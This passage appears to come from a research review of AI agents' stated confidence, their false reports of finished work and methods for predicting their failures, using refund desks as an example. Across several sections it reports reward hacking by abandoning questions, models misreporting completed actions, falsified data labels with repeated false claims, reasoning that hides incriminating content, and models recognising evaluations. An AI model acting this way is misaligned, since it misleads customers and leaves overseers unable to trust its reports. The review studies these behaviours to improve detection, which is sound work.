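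Reading back can't reveal that the customer meant the other pair of headphones. It should therefore lower the agent's confidence when an action failed or never happened, but could well raise it when the agent carried out the wrong action. A tidy patch reassured Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer in a similar way.

A company could test this cheaply on a simulated support desk by running the same cases with and without a required read-back. It should compare confidence separately for cases with missing actions and cases with wrong ones, because an overall average could hide opposite effects.

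### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues then tried to train the overconfidence away. Their agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, gave an answer and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The ordinary training method, Search-R1, rewards a correct answer in the right format and ignores confidence. The simplest change is to subtract a Brier penalty:

$$R = c - \lambda\,(q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is the stated confidence as a fraction, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The version with $\lambda = 1$ comes from an earlier method called RLCR.

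That version gives the agent almost nothing to gain from trying hard questions. If the agent's real chance of being right is $r$ and it reports this honestly, its expected reward is $r - \lambda r(1-r)$, which is $r^2$ when $\lambda = 1$. A question with a 10% chance of success then has an expected reward of only 0.01, compared with 0.07 when $\lambda = 1/3$.

With $\lambda = 1$, the smallest model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 22%, but its confidence scores looked very good, with an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.94. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent collected reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

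The published figures suggest what it learned to do. Suppose the agent only ever says 0% or 100%, and is always wrong when it says 0%. Its Brier score of 0.091 then means that 9.1% of its answers were wrong at 100% confidence. It got 77.7% of the questions wrong in all, so the other 68.6% were wrong at 0%. The AUROC comes to

$$\frac{68.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 9.1}{77.7} = 0.94$$

which matches the published value, and the same calculation works for the other two question sets. So the agent seems to have given up on about two thirds of the questions and reported zero confidence in them. A high AUROC is less impressive when an agent earns it by abandoning work.

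The reward that Xuan and colleagues prefer keeps right and wrong answers further apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\,\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer earns at least 1, even at zero confidence, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. If $r$ is the probability that the answer is right, the confidence that maximises the expected reward is $\beta_1 r / (\beta_1 r + \beta_2(1-r))$, so honest reporting is optimal only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. With equal weights $\beta$, the formula is a rescaled version of the simpler one, with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. The benefit therefore probably comes from a large enough bonus for being right, rather than from the new formula itself.

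| Model and reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 43% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 35% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, preferred reward | 46% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 37% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 61% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 41% | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preferred reward | 69% | 0.24 | 0.64 | 41% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
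| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 46% | 0.45 | 0.63 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, preferred reward | 46% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 42% | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The AUROC gains of roughly 0.06 to 0.10 are the most encouraging result, because recalibration can't produce them and they came with no real loss of accuracy. The ECE gains are less impressive than they look, because Xuan and colleagues compared them with a recalibration whose one setting they had fixed in advance. Fitting that setting to questions with known answers would probably have brought the recalibration's ECE much closer to zero.

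The improvement carried over to new settings to varying degrees. Calibration improved on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 questions that the agents hadn't trained on, and also when the agents used a commercial web search service instead of the old copy of Wikipedia. For maths, Xuan and colleagues trained a separate code-running agent with the same reward, which tests the method rather than the trained agents. On AIME 2024, that agent's ECE fell only from 0.69 to 0.57 and its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.55, so its confidence scores still barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

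All of these tasks have short answers that a program can mark, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial models. A support desk would first need reliable outcomes for many cases, because the reward depends on $c$. If it counted customer silence as success, the training would reward high confidence in false successes.

### Grading that rewards a guess

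Most training and testing gives an agent no credit for admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" is never the best answer under right-or-wrong grading. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, and abstaining scores zero, so even a 1% guess is better than abstaining. If the model lost $k$ points for a wrong answer, guessing would be better only when $p$ was above $k/(1+k)$. With a 3-point penalty, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

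Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular tests use right-or-wrong grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including the coding test SWE-bench. τ-bench's pass-or-fail grading has much the same effect. If a correct refund was possible and the agent didn't make it, the agent scores zero whether it falsely reports a refund or admits it couldn't make one.

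The best evidence for this account comes from changing the reward used in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full credit for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. Out of 100 questions, it would now get about 18 right and 27 wrong, compared with more than 70 wrong before.

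In return, the model answered a few questions fewer correctly, and if this were the only reward, it would do best by always abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls this trade-off. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

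These experiments show that rewards affect whether a model answers, but they provide less evidence about the confidence it states afterwards. A grader that ignores stated confidence does not directly reward a model for stating 95% rather than 60%. Right-or-wrong grading therefore better explains why an agent goes ahead with a doubtful refund than why it then reports being nearly certain.

The tool study also gives mixed support. Training for correct answers raised the search agent's confidence in its wrong answers by about 5 points, but the maths agent's confidence fell by 2 to 5 points during its training. Rabanser and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA, so a laboratory can apparently train against whatever pressure grading creates.

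### Training on human preferences

The other account better explains why stated confidence is high. Companies often train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. A chat model trained on such scores learns that claiming to be sure raises its reward. They tested two fixes. The first added confidence scores to the reward model's training data so that it could learn to match confidence to quality. The second kept the reward model unchanged but adjusted each answer's reward according to how far that reward was above or below a running average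 of past rewards. Both fixes reduced calibration error, and the resulting models performed about as well as those trained the ordinary way.

This kind of pressure raises every confidence score, whether the agent handled the case well or badly. Recalibration can correct that unless the scores cluster at the top of the scale, as Gemini 3.5 Flash's did on the airline tasks.

Later work supports the idea but adds other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attributes the bias partly to human annotators, who often prefer confident and fluent answers. It also lists fine-tuning that concentrates the model's token probabilities on fewer words, and the lack of any mechanism for distinguishing gaps in the model's knowledge from ambiguity in the question.

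The search agents in the tool study became more confident in wrong answers during extra training that used no human preferences, only a check of the answer and its format. The models had already been through other training, so earlier preference training could have contributed to their high initial confidence, but it can't account for the later rise.

No one has tested either account directly on support agents. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same agent on the same cases, varying only whether the reward depends on stated confidence.

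### What the laboratories measure

AI companies now test their own models for false reports of finished work, mainly in coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three relevant tests. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.)

In the first test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports, then checked their final messages for false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a search tool that didn't work, and counted how often they failed to mention the problem. Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

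The third test is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write a new final turn with simulated tool results, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. OpenAI's examples of low-severity misbehaviour are overstating confidence and overclaiming success.

Anthropic measures how often its models write dishonest summaries of their coding work. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the rate was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has since fallen to 4.6%.

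| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: misleading reports on coding tasks chosen to provoke them | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: failure to mention a broken search tool | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: low-severity flags of every kind in simulated staff coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.6% |
| Anthropic: dishonest code summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 card: 4.6% |

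Newer models clearly do better on these tests. But while false reports fell by 75–90% on the tests built to provoke them, Astra's low-severity flags fell by only 30%. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to expect smaller gains in everyday work. OpenAI warns that the rates on its provoked coding tasks don't match those in normal use.

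Another reason for caution is that Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated staff tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Google's cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026. Advani's count is more directly relevant to false reports in customer service, although its Gemini models are older than Argon.

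None of the tests from OpenAI and Anthropic uses a refund desk. The test with the broken search tool comes closest, because a support agent also has to decide whether to mention that a tool failed. A model that does well on that test should be less likely to announce a refund after an error message. The test doesn't show what the model would do after a refund call that worked but specified the wrong item.

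### Mistakes, carelessness and knowing misstatement

An agent that falsely says "Your refund has been processed" may have got there in different ways:

- Mistaken belief: everything the agent saw suggested that the refund was right, for example because the tool accepted a return of the wrong item.
- Careless reporting: the agent never checked, and stated a guess as a fact.
- Knowing misstatement: the agent had registered that the refund failed and reported success anyway.

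"Belief" and "knowing" are shorthand here for what the model's inputs and internal workings support. Anthropic similarly separates truthfulness (asserting only what the model believes) from calibration (expressing suitable uncertainty) and non-deception (not creating false impressions), according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. An agent that makes a sincere mistake about the headphones can meet the truthfulness standard and still leave the customer without a refund.

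Logs are useful for detecting carelessness because they show whether the agent made a check. Smyth and colleagues used them to count reviewers that never opened some of the files. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the part of Anthropic's June card that covers real work inside the company. It describes 886 sessions and recurring failures that include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. However, logs alone can't show why an agent skipped a check.

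Telling a knowing misstatement from an error is much harder. An agent that ignores an error message had the correct information but may have failed to use it. Written reasoning can help, but in the traces Advani read, agents argued that an action should have worked, and those arguments could be sincere mistakes or justifications for a conclusion already reached. OpenAI says that honest mistakes can be hard to tell from strategic misbehaviour when a monitor sees only a model's actions. It also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so the reasoning is becoming weaker evidence.

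*Section 4a*, another summary of the April card, says that Anthropic regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while Mythos Preview was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed none. This suggests that some misconduct is more than an oversight. But it doesn't show that false completion reports are usually deliberate, because it concerns forbidden actions, and the same summary reports far fewer misleading claims by the model about its own actions.

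In a simulated research task that the evaluation group Apollo Research ran for OpenAI's card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. This suggests the false labels were not ordinary errors, which the explanation should have affected less, although it might also have made the model more careful. When asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

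A company's standing instructions to its agent, called the system prompt, can also lead the agent to say things it knows are false. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that tell it to assert claims it knows to be false. A support desk that tells its agent always to reassure customers may therefore be causing some of the agent's false reports of success.

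For the refund and booking failures on simulated support desks, the evidence can often show that the agent skipped a check or ignored an error, but it rarely shows whether the agent noticed the problem. Whether it noticed affects what a company should try. Requiring the agent to read back the record can correct a careless report, and may expose a knowingly false one if software compares the record with the closing message. It does little when the agent has misunderstood what the customer wanted.

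## Which confidence signals predict failure in service conversations

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three kinds of confidence score on the same conversations: the agent's self-assessment, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated runs. They ran five models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4o mini and MiniMax-M3) on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, and on 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a more general test of tool use.

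Each task had one main run, in which the model always chose its most likely next token, followed by three more runs with some randomness. Each score was used to predict whether the main run succeeded.

### Turning a conversation into one number

A conversation yields thousands of token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan used only the tokens of each turn's action, meaning a tool call or a message to the customer. One common score takes the geometric mean of a turn's token probabilities, then averages over the turns:

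$$s_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L_i} p_{i,j}\Big)^{1/L_i} \qquad\qquad C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i$$

Here $p_{i,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ in turn $i$, $L_i$ is the number of tokens in that turn, and $T$ is the number of turns.

This average can hide uncertainty about a single important token. Suppose an agent writes a 20-token tool call to return an order, and it could choose either of two orders. The token that decides between them has a probability of 50%, and the other 19 have 99% each. The turn still scores 96%. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root gives 41%, which reflects the uncertainty but also lowers the scores of longer messages. A fluent closing message of 200 tokens, each at 99%, would score only 13%.

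Combining the turns causes the same difficulty. Instead of averaging, one can take the least confident turn, the first turn or the last. Oh and colleagues relate these shortcuts to the total uncertainty of the agent's actions:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(\text{action}_t) \;\ge\; \max_t U(\text{action}_t) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, U(\text{action}_t)$$

where the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. Each shortcut gives at most the full total, but this doesn't mean that it ranks conversations in the same order. Oh and colleagues require a good measure to be lower on average for successful conversations than for failed ones. That is a modest requirement, because the averages can differ while most of the individual scores overlap.

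Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores for each step aren't enough to determine how likely the whole case is to succeed. If a case has two steps and each is right 90% of the time, the case succeeds 90% of the time if the steps always fail together, but only 80% of the time if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* to show that calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated trajectory.

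Self-assessment avoids this problem by scoring the whole conversation. The model reads the transcript up to the agent's last action, along with the policy and the list of tools. In one version, it answers TRUE or FALSE to whether the agent succeeded, and the score is the probability of the token TRUE. In the other, it answers yes or no and states the probability that the answer is right, so "no" at 80% becomes a score of 20%.

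Agreement scores compare the main run with the extra runs. Bouchard and Chauhan compared closing messages, the tools that the agent used, and the final result. Their simplest measure for tools is action-set agreement:

$$\text{ASC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|S \cap S_j|}{|S \cup S_j|}$$

$S$ is the set of action types in the main run, $S_j$ is the set in extra run $j$, and $m$ is the number of extra runs. For each extra run, the fraction is the number of action types it shares with the main run, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two.

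For example, the main run might consist of finding the customer, looking up the order, returning an item and writing messages.

| Extra run | Difference from the main run | Shared types / all types | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4 / 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Exchanges the item instead of returning it | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Makes no change to the order | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |

The score is the average of the three, 0.78. The measure ignores what the agent put into each call, so four runs that returned four different items would score a perfect 1.

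To compare results rather than tools, Bouchard and Chauhan had Gemini Flash-Lite read pairs of transcripts and judge whether both runs reached the same outcome. This is easier than judging whether a run was right, the task at which most of Advani's judges failed. According to the final databases in the retail and airline domains, 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs.

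### Average results, with and without hindsight

| Type of score | Versions compared | Extra work per case | Average AUROC of the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | None | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on tools | 4 | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement on closing messages | 1 | Three more runs and a small language model | 0.603 |
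| Agreement on outcome, by a judge | 1 | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

These averages favour the types with many versions, because Bouchard and Chauhan took whichever version had the highest AUROC for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A company has to choose a version before it knows which will work best. On the 15 combinations that involve a service desk, the token scores averaged 0.62 when the best version was picked for each combination, but the best single version averaged 0.53 when used for all of them.

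The next table removes the hindsight by using one version everywhere. Most of its figures are averages of the AUROCs that Bouchard and Chauhan published for each model and domain. The last two rows rank conversations by length instead of a confidence score, and predict that shorter ones succeeded.

| Score used in every setting | Airline | All three service desks |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities in the last turn | 0.56 | 0.53 |
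| Self-assessment, TRUE or FALSE | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Action-set agreement | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on outcome, by a judge | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Fewer agent turns | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Fewer tool calls | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Counting turns takes almost no computation, yet on average it predicted failure better than every score except the judge's, and on airline cases it beat the judge too. MiniMax-M3's failed airline conversations averaged 19 turns, compared with 12 for its successful ones. Lin and colleagues found something similar with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, where the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

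Companies testing a confidence score should therefore first compare it with conversation length. Some of the more elaborate scores may work partly by detecting long conversations. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the scores and the counts side by side, so their results don't show how much a score adds once the length is known.

Conversation length probably helps detect visible trouble, such as failed calls and customers repeating themselves. It is less likely to help when an agent quickly and smoothly returns the wrong headphones.

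### Scores that rank failures above successes

For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, a confidence score computed by multiplying the token probabilities within each turn and averaging over turns had an AUROC of 0.725. The score from the first turn alone had an AUROC of 0.228 on the same conversations, so the agent was usually more confident at the start of failed conversations than at the start of successful ones.

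Reversing the first-turn score would help with one model but hurt with GPT-4o mini, for which the score had an AUROC of 0.61 on the same tasks. Of the 240 AUROCs for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. Most of these could be due to chance, but 21 had 95% intervals entirely below 0.5, and 15 of those were in telecom.

Self-assessment did much better on telecom cases, where the TRUE-or-FALSE version scored between 0.61 and 0.85. On airline cases, it scored 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini, and reached only 0.66 for MiniMax-M3. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both handled 74% of airline cases correctly, so you can't tell from a model's success rate whether it can assess itself. Calibration also varied widely, with self-assessment ECEs from 0.05 to 0.56.

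Oh and colleagues also got weak results when they prompted two larger models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, for a confidence score after every turn and averaged the scores.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
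| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96% | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Each task was run only once, and Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four telecom tasks, so its telecom figures mean very little. GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom is the clearest evidence here that a confidence score can be useful.

Averaging an agent's uncertainty over turns fails as a signal, possibly because it treats all doubt alike. An agent that is unsure which flight a customer wants should ask, and the answer should lower its uncertainty. The average still counts the earlier doubt against the agent. A proposed alternative subtracts the information gained from a good question or lookup, but that gain is difficult to estimate.

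Small samples make the comparison between types of score imprecise. In Bouchard and Chauhan's data, the 95% confidence interval typically extends about 0.10 either side of the AUROC, and about 0.17 in the eight combinations with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On airline cases, the best agreement score had a higher AUROC than the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.87 versus 0.43).

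Four of the five models are also small, and two of them failed at least three quarters of their airline cases. Stronger agents may make different mistakes. If they mostly fail on requests that mislead them every time, agreement between runs could be less useful.

### When repeated runs make the same mistake

Agreement measures how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs, so it can reveal a case that the agent could have decided either way, but not a mistake that it makes every time. If a customer's message seems to point to the wrong order, or the agent always misreads the same policy clause, repeated runs will produce the same wrong refund. Im's small judge was similarly consistent without being accurate.

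Bouchard and Chauhan measured this by grouping pairs of runs according to whether each had succeeded. In the three service domains, the judge found the same outcome in:

- 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded;
- 22% of pairs in which only one did;
- 40% of pairs in which both failed.

Failed runs thus agree with each other much less often than successful ones do, which is why the score works at all. But 40% is high enough to cause trouble when an agent fails often. Let $q$ be the chance of success on a task, and suppose it is the same for every task. The expected agreement with another run is then

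$$\text{after a success: } 0.95q + 0.22(1-q) \qquad \text{after a failure: } 0.22q + 0.40(1-q)$$

Successful and failed runs would have equal agreement scores at $q \approx 0.20$. Below that, failed runs would score higher. This is only a rough guide because real tasks differ in difficulty, but it fits the results for GPT-4o mini on telecom. That agent succeeded 11% of the time, and the judge's agreement score had an AUROC of 0.34.

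Current agents succeed much more often than that, but a high average success rate can still include some requests that the agent gets wrong every time, and agreement will miss those failures.

As with stated confidence, wrong answer keys make agreement look worse than it is.

### Why a company can't easily repeat a conversation

Running a case three more times roughly quadruples its cost, and the judge that compares the runs adds only about $0.002 per task. More runs would probably help, since the judge's average AUROC on the service desks rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three.

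To rerun a conversation, a company would need a simulated customer as well as a copy of its records, because a real customer won't go through the refund conversation four times. A benchmark already has a simulated customer, which it can restart from the same hidden instruction. To write a simulated customer from the transcript, the company would have to know what the real customer wanted, and that may be exactly what the agent misunderstood.

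Bouchard and Chauhan also tested a kind of agreement score that needs no new customer. At each of the 647 points where GPT-4o mini had acted in its airline conversations, they kept the transcript fixed and sampled five alternative next actions without carrying them out. The best score from this method had an AUROC of only 0.59, based on 12 successes and 38 failures. Of their agreement scores, this kind is the closest to what a company could use on real conversations, but there is little evidence yet that it works.

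To see token probabilities, Bouchard and Chauhan had every agent write its tool calls as ordinary text. Most deployed agents instead use a built-in tool-calling system, which may not reveal comparable probabilities.

### TRACER and the worst moments

A different approach is to look in the transcript for signs of trouble. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, combine four such signs, scored at each step:

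- **Surprise:** how improbable the words were, leaving out common words, numbers and highly predictable tokens.
- **Repetition:** how closely the agent's message matches one of its own recent messages in both meaning and wording, as when it keeps asking for the same order number.
- **Tool mismatch:** how far the tool's result is in meaning from the call that the agent made.
- **Poor coordination:** how far the customer's reply is in meaning from the agent's last message.

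The risk of a step is the largest of the four, after weighting:

$$r_t = \max\big(\text{surprise},\; \alpha\,\text{repetition},\; \beta\,\text{tool mismatch},\; \gamma\,\text{poor coordination}\big)$$

TRACER then combines the average of the riskiest steps with the single riskiest one:

$$\text{risk} = (1-w)\cdot \text{average of the riskiest share } k \;+\; w \cdot \max_t r_t$$

Tayebati and colleagues give the riskiest steps more weight because they think a few critical episodes cause most failures. For example, a 20-step conversation with a risk of 0.9 at one step and 0.2 at the rest has an average risk of 0.235, lower than that of a conversation with a risk of 0.25 at every step. If TRACER uses the riskiest 10% of steps and $w = 0.5$, the first conversation scores 0.725 and the second scores 0.25.

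TRACER was compared with two kinds of entropy, the agent's stated confidence, and SAUP, an earlier method that weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation at that step. The tests used τ²-bench with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini.

| Domain | AUROC of TRACER, three agents | AUROC of the best alternative for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.73–0.74 | 0.54–0.67 |
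| Retail | 0.67–0.71 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Telecom | 0.69–0.81 | 0.65–0.69 |

TRACER came first in all nine tests. Its largest reported improvement, 37.1%, is a relative increase from 0.541 to 0.742 for GPT-4.1 mini on airline cases. The smallest improvement in the results is about 6%, although the text gives 4.7%.

These results are good for a method that needs no repeated runs, but Tayebati and colleagues tuned TRACER's weights on separate τ²-bench conversations, which gives it an advantage over alternatives with nothing to tune. Taking the largest sign at each step also mattered less than expected from the theory. Adding the signs together instead lowered the AUROC by 0.03 or less in eight of the nine tests.

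TRACER's signals would also miss some typical refund mistakes. If the agent returns the wrong item, the tool's result still matches the call, so there is no mismatch to flag. The surprise score leaves out purely numeric tokens, so uncertainty about the digits of an order number or refund amount may not count. A customer who believes the refund is on its way also gives no sign of poor coordination.

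For GPT-4.1 mini on airline cases, a score based only on the customer's side of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.725, almost as high as the full score. A language model writes the customer's messages in the simulation, so TRACER can include their token probabilities. Real customers' messages have no such probabilities, so TRACER can use only the comparison of meaning for them.

### Early warnings

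Tayebati and colleagues also report that TRACER can warn of failure early, which would give staff time to step in. In 97.3% of the failed conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail, the score crossed a fixed threshold within the first fifth of the conversation. However, the analysis covers only failed conversations, and a low enough threshold would flag nearly all conversations at the start, including successful ones.

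This agent's retail AUROC of 0.673 allows a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Suppose the early scores separate failures from successes no better than the final scores do, and the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 97.3% of failures would then also flag about 90% of successes, which is too many for it to be of much use.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks. Its tests include expert-level exam questions, so the finding may not apply to customer service, where an agent may misidentify the customer's order in its first few turns.

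### Tracing doubt back to earlier steps

TRACER scores each step largely on its own. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes RUPA, a method that links each step to the earlier ones it depends on. Doubt about an early lookup can then still count when the agent uses the result ten messages later.

RUPA treats every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a network. It links points when, for example, one repeats another, responds to an error or continues the same line of reasoning. Each step $t$ then takes on a weighted average of the doubt at the earlier points linked to it:

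$$G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it}\,(P_i + Q_{it})}{\sum_i w_{it}}$$

$P_i$ is the doubt stored at earlier point $i$, and $w_{it}$ is the strength of the link, which fades with distance. $Q_{it}$ measures how far the step has drifted from the original request, and applies only to links back to that request. RUPA mixes $G_t$ with a fading average of all past doubt, then adds the current step's uncertainty. Repetition has the strongest links by default, as one might expect, since conversation length alone predicts failure well.

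Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on τ²-bench with six open-weight models. They ran other methods on the same conversations, including TRACER and UProp, which separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty carried over from earlier decisions.

| Agent on τ²-bench | Token entropy | TRACER | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
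| Gemma4-26B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

RUPA had the highest average, but UProp beat it on two of the six models, by a wide margin on GPT-OSS-120B. TRACER's original results didn't carry over well. Its average lead over plain token entropy was only about 0.02, compared with 0.16 in Tayebati and colleagues' own tests. This may be because the tests used different models, or because TRACER needs its weights tuned for each new agent.

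In both papers, the researchers' own method scored highest. Results for the same method can also vary widely between studies. SAUP averaged 0.66 in Ma and colleagues' tests, while Bouchard and Chauhan's controls based on it averaged about 0.43 on the service desks. However, Bouchard and Chauhan had to adapt SAUP and don't consider their version a fair test of it.

There is some evidence that RUPA's links help. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random links lowered RUPA's average AUROC over three benchmarks from 0.72 to 0.68. But differences of this size are hard to interpret on small test sets. In a preliminary test by Ma and colleagues, a random score had an AUROC of 0.44 on airline cases instead of the expected 0.5.

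Like the airline self-reports, these comparisons don't separate false successes from honest failures. Of the signals covered so far, only Advani's LLM judges and word-based classifier have figures for false successes specifically. Researchers could get the same figures for the other scores with little extra work, by using Advani's phrase search to sort the failed conversations they already have and then comparing the false successes with the correct closings.

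## Correcting confidence scores with recorded outcomes

A company that knows how some of its past cases turned out can correct its agent's confidence scores without changing the agent. If cases scored at 95% succeeded only 70% of the time, the company can replace the 95% with 70%. This corrects the scores' values but not how they rank cases. Improving the ranking requires information that the scores don't contain.

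### Fitting a map from scores to success rates

Recalibration takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases with both the agent's raw score and a known outcome, preferably from records or audits rather than from customer silence.
2. Split the cases at random into two parts.
3. Use one part to fit a map from raw scores to success rates.
4. Apply the map to the other part and compare the new scores with the outcomes.

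Without the last step, the map would look more accurate than it is, because it is partly fitted to chance patterns in the cases used to make it.

Platt scaling is a common way to fit the map:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad x = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score as a fraction, $x$ is its log-odds, and $p$ is the corrected probability. Fitting finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Changing $a$ moves all the corrected probabilities up or down, and $b$ controls how much they differ when the raw scores differ. If $b$ is zero, every case gets the base rate. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises.

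A simpler method, temperature scaling, leaves out $a$. It can pull scores towards 50% but never past it, so it fails when an agent always states more than 50% and succeeds less than half the time. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) gives the example of Gemma3-1B, a small model that got only 25.5% of a set of science questions right and had an ECE of 0.69. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.26, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.03.

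Both methods can correct a large error with few cases. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports substantial improvements with 50 examples. But if an agent succeeds in 80% of 50 cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that an agent reporting 95% confidence is overconfident if it succeeds 60% of the time, but not to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 90% one.

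### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a map $g$ always rises with the raw score, then

$$g(s_i) > g(s_j) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s_i > s_j$$

Every pair therefore keeps its order, every tie remains a tie, and AUROC can't change. A Platt map has this property whenever $b$ is positive, and $b$ was positive for all 22 combinations of model and question set that Shen tested.

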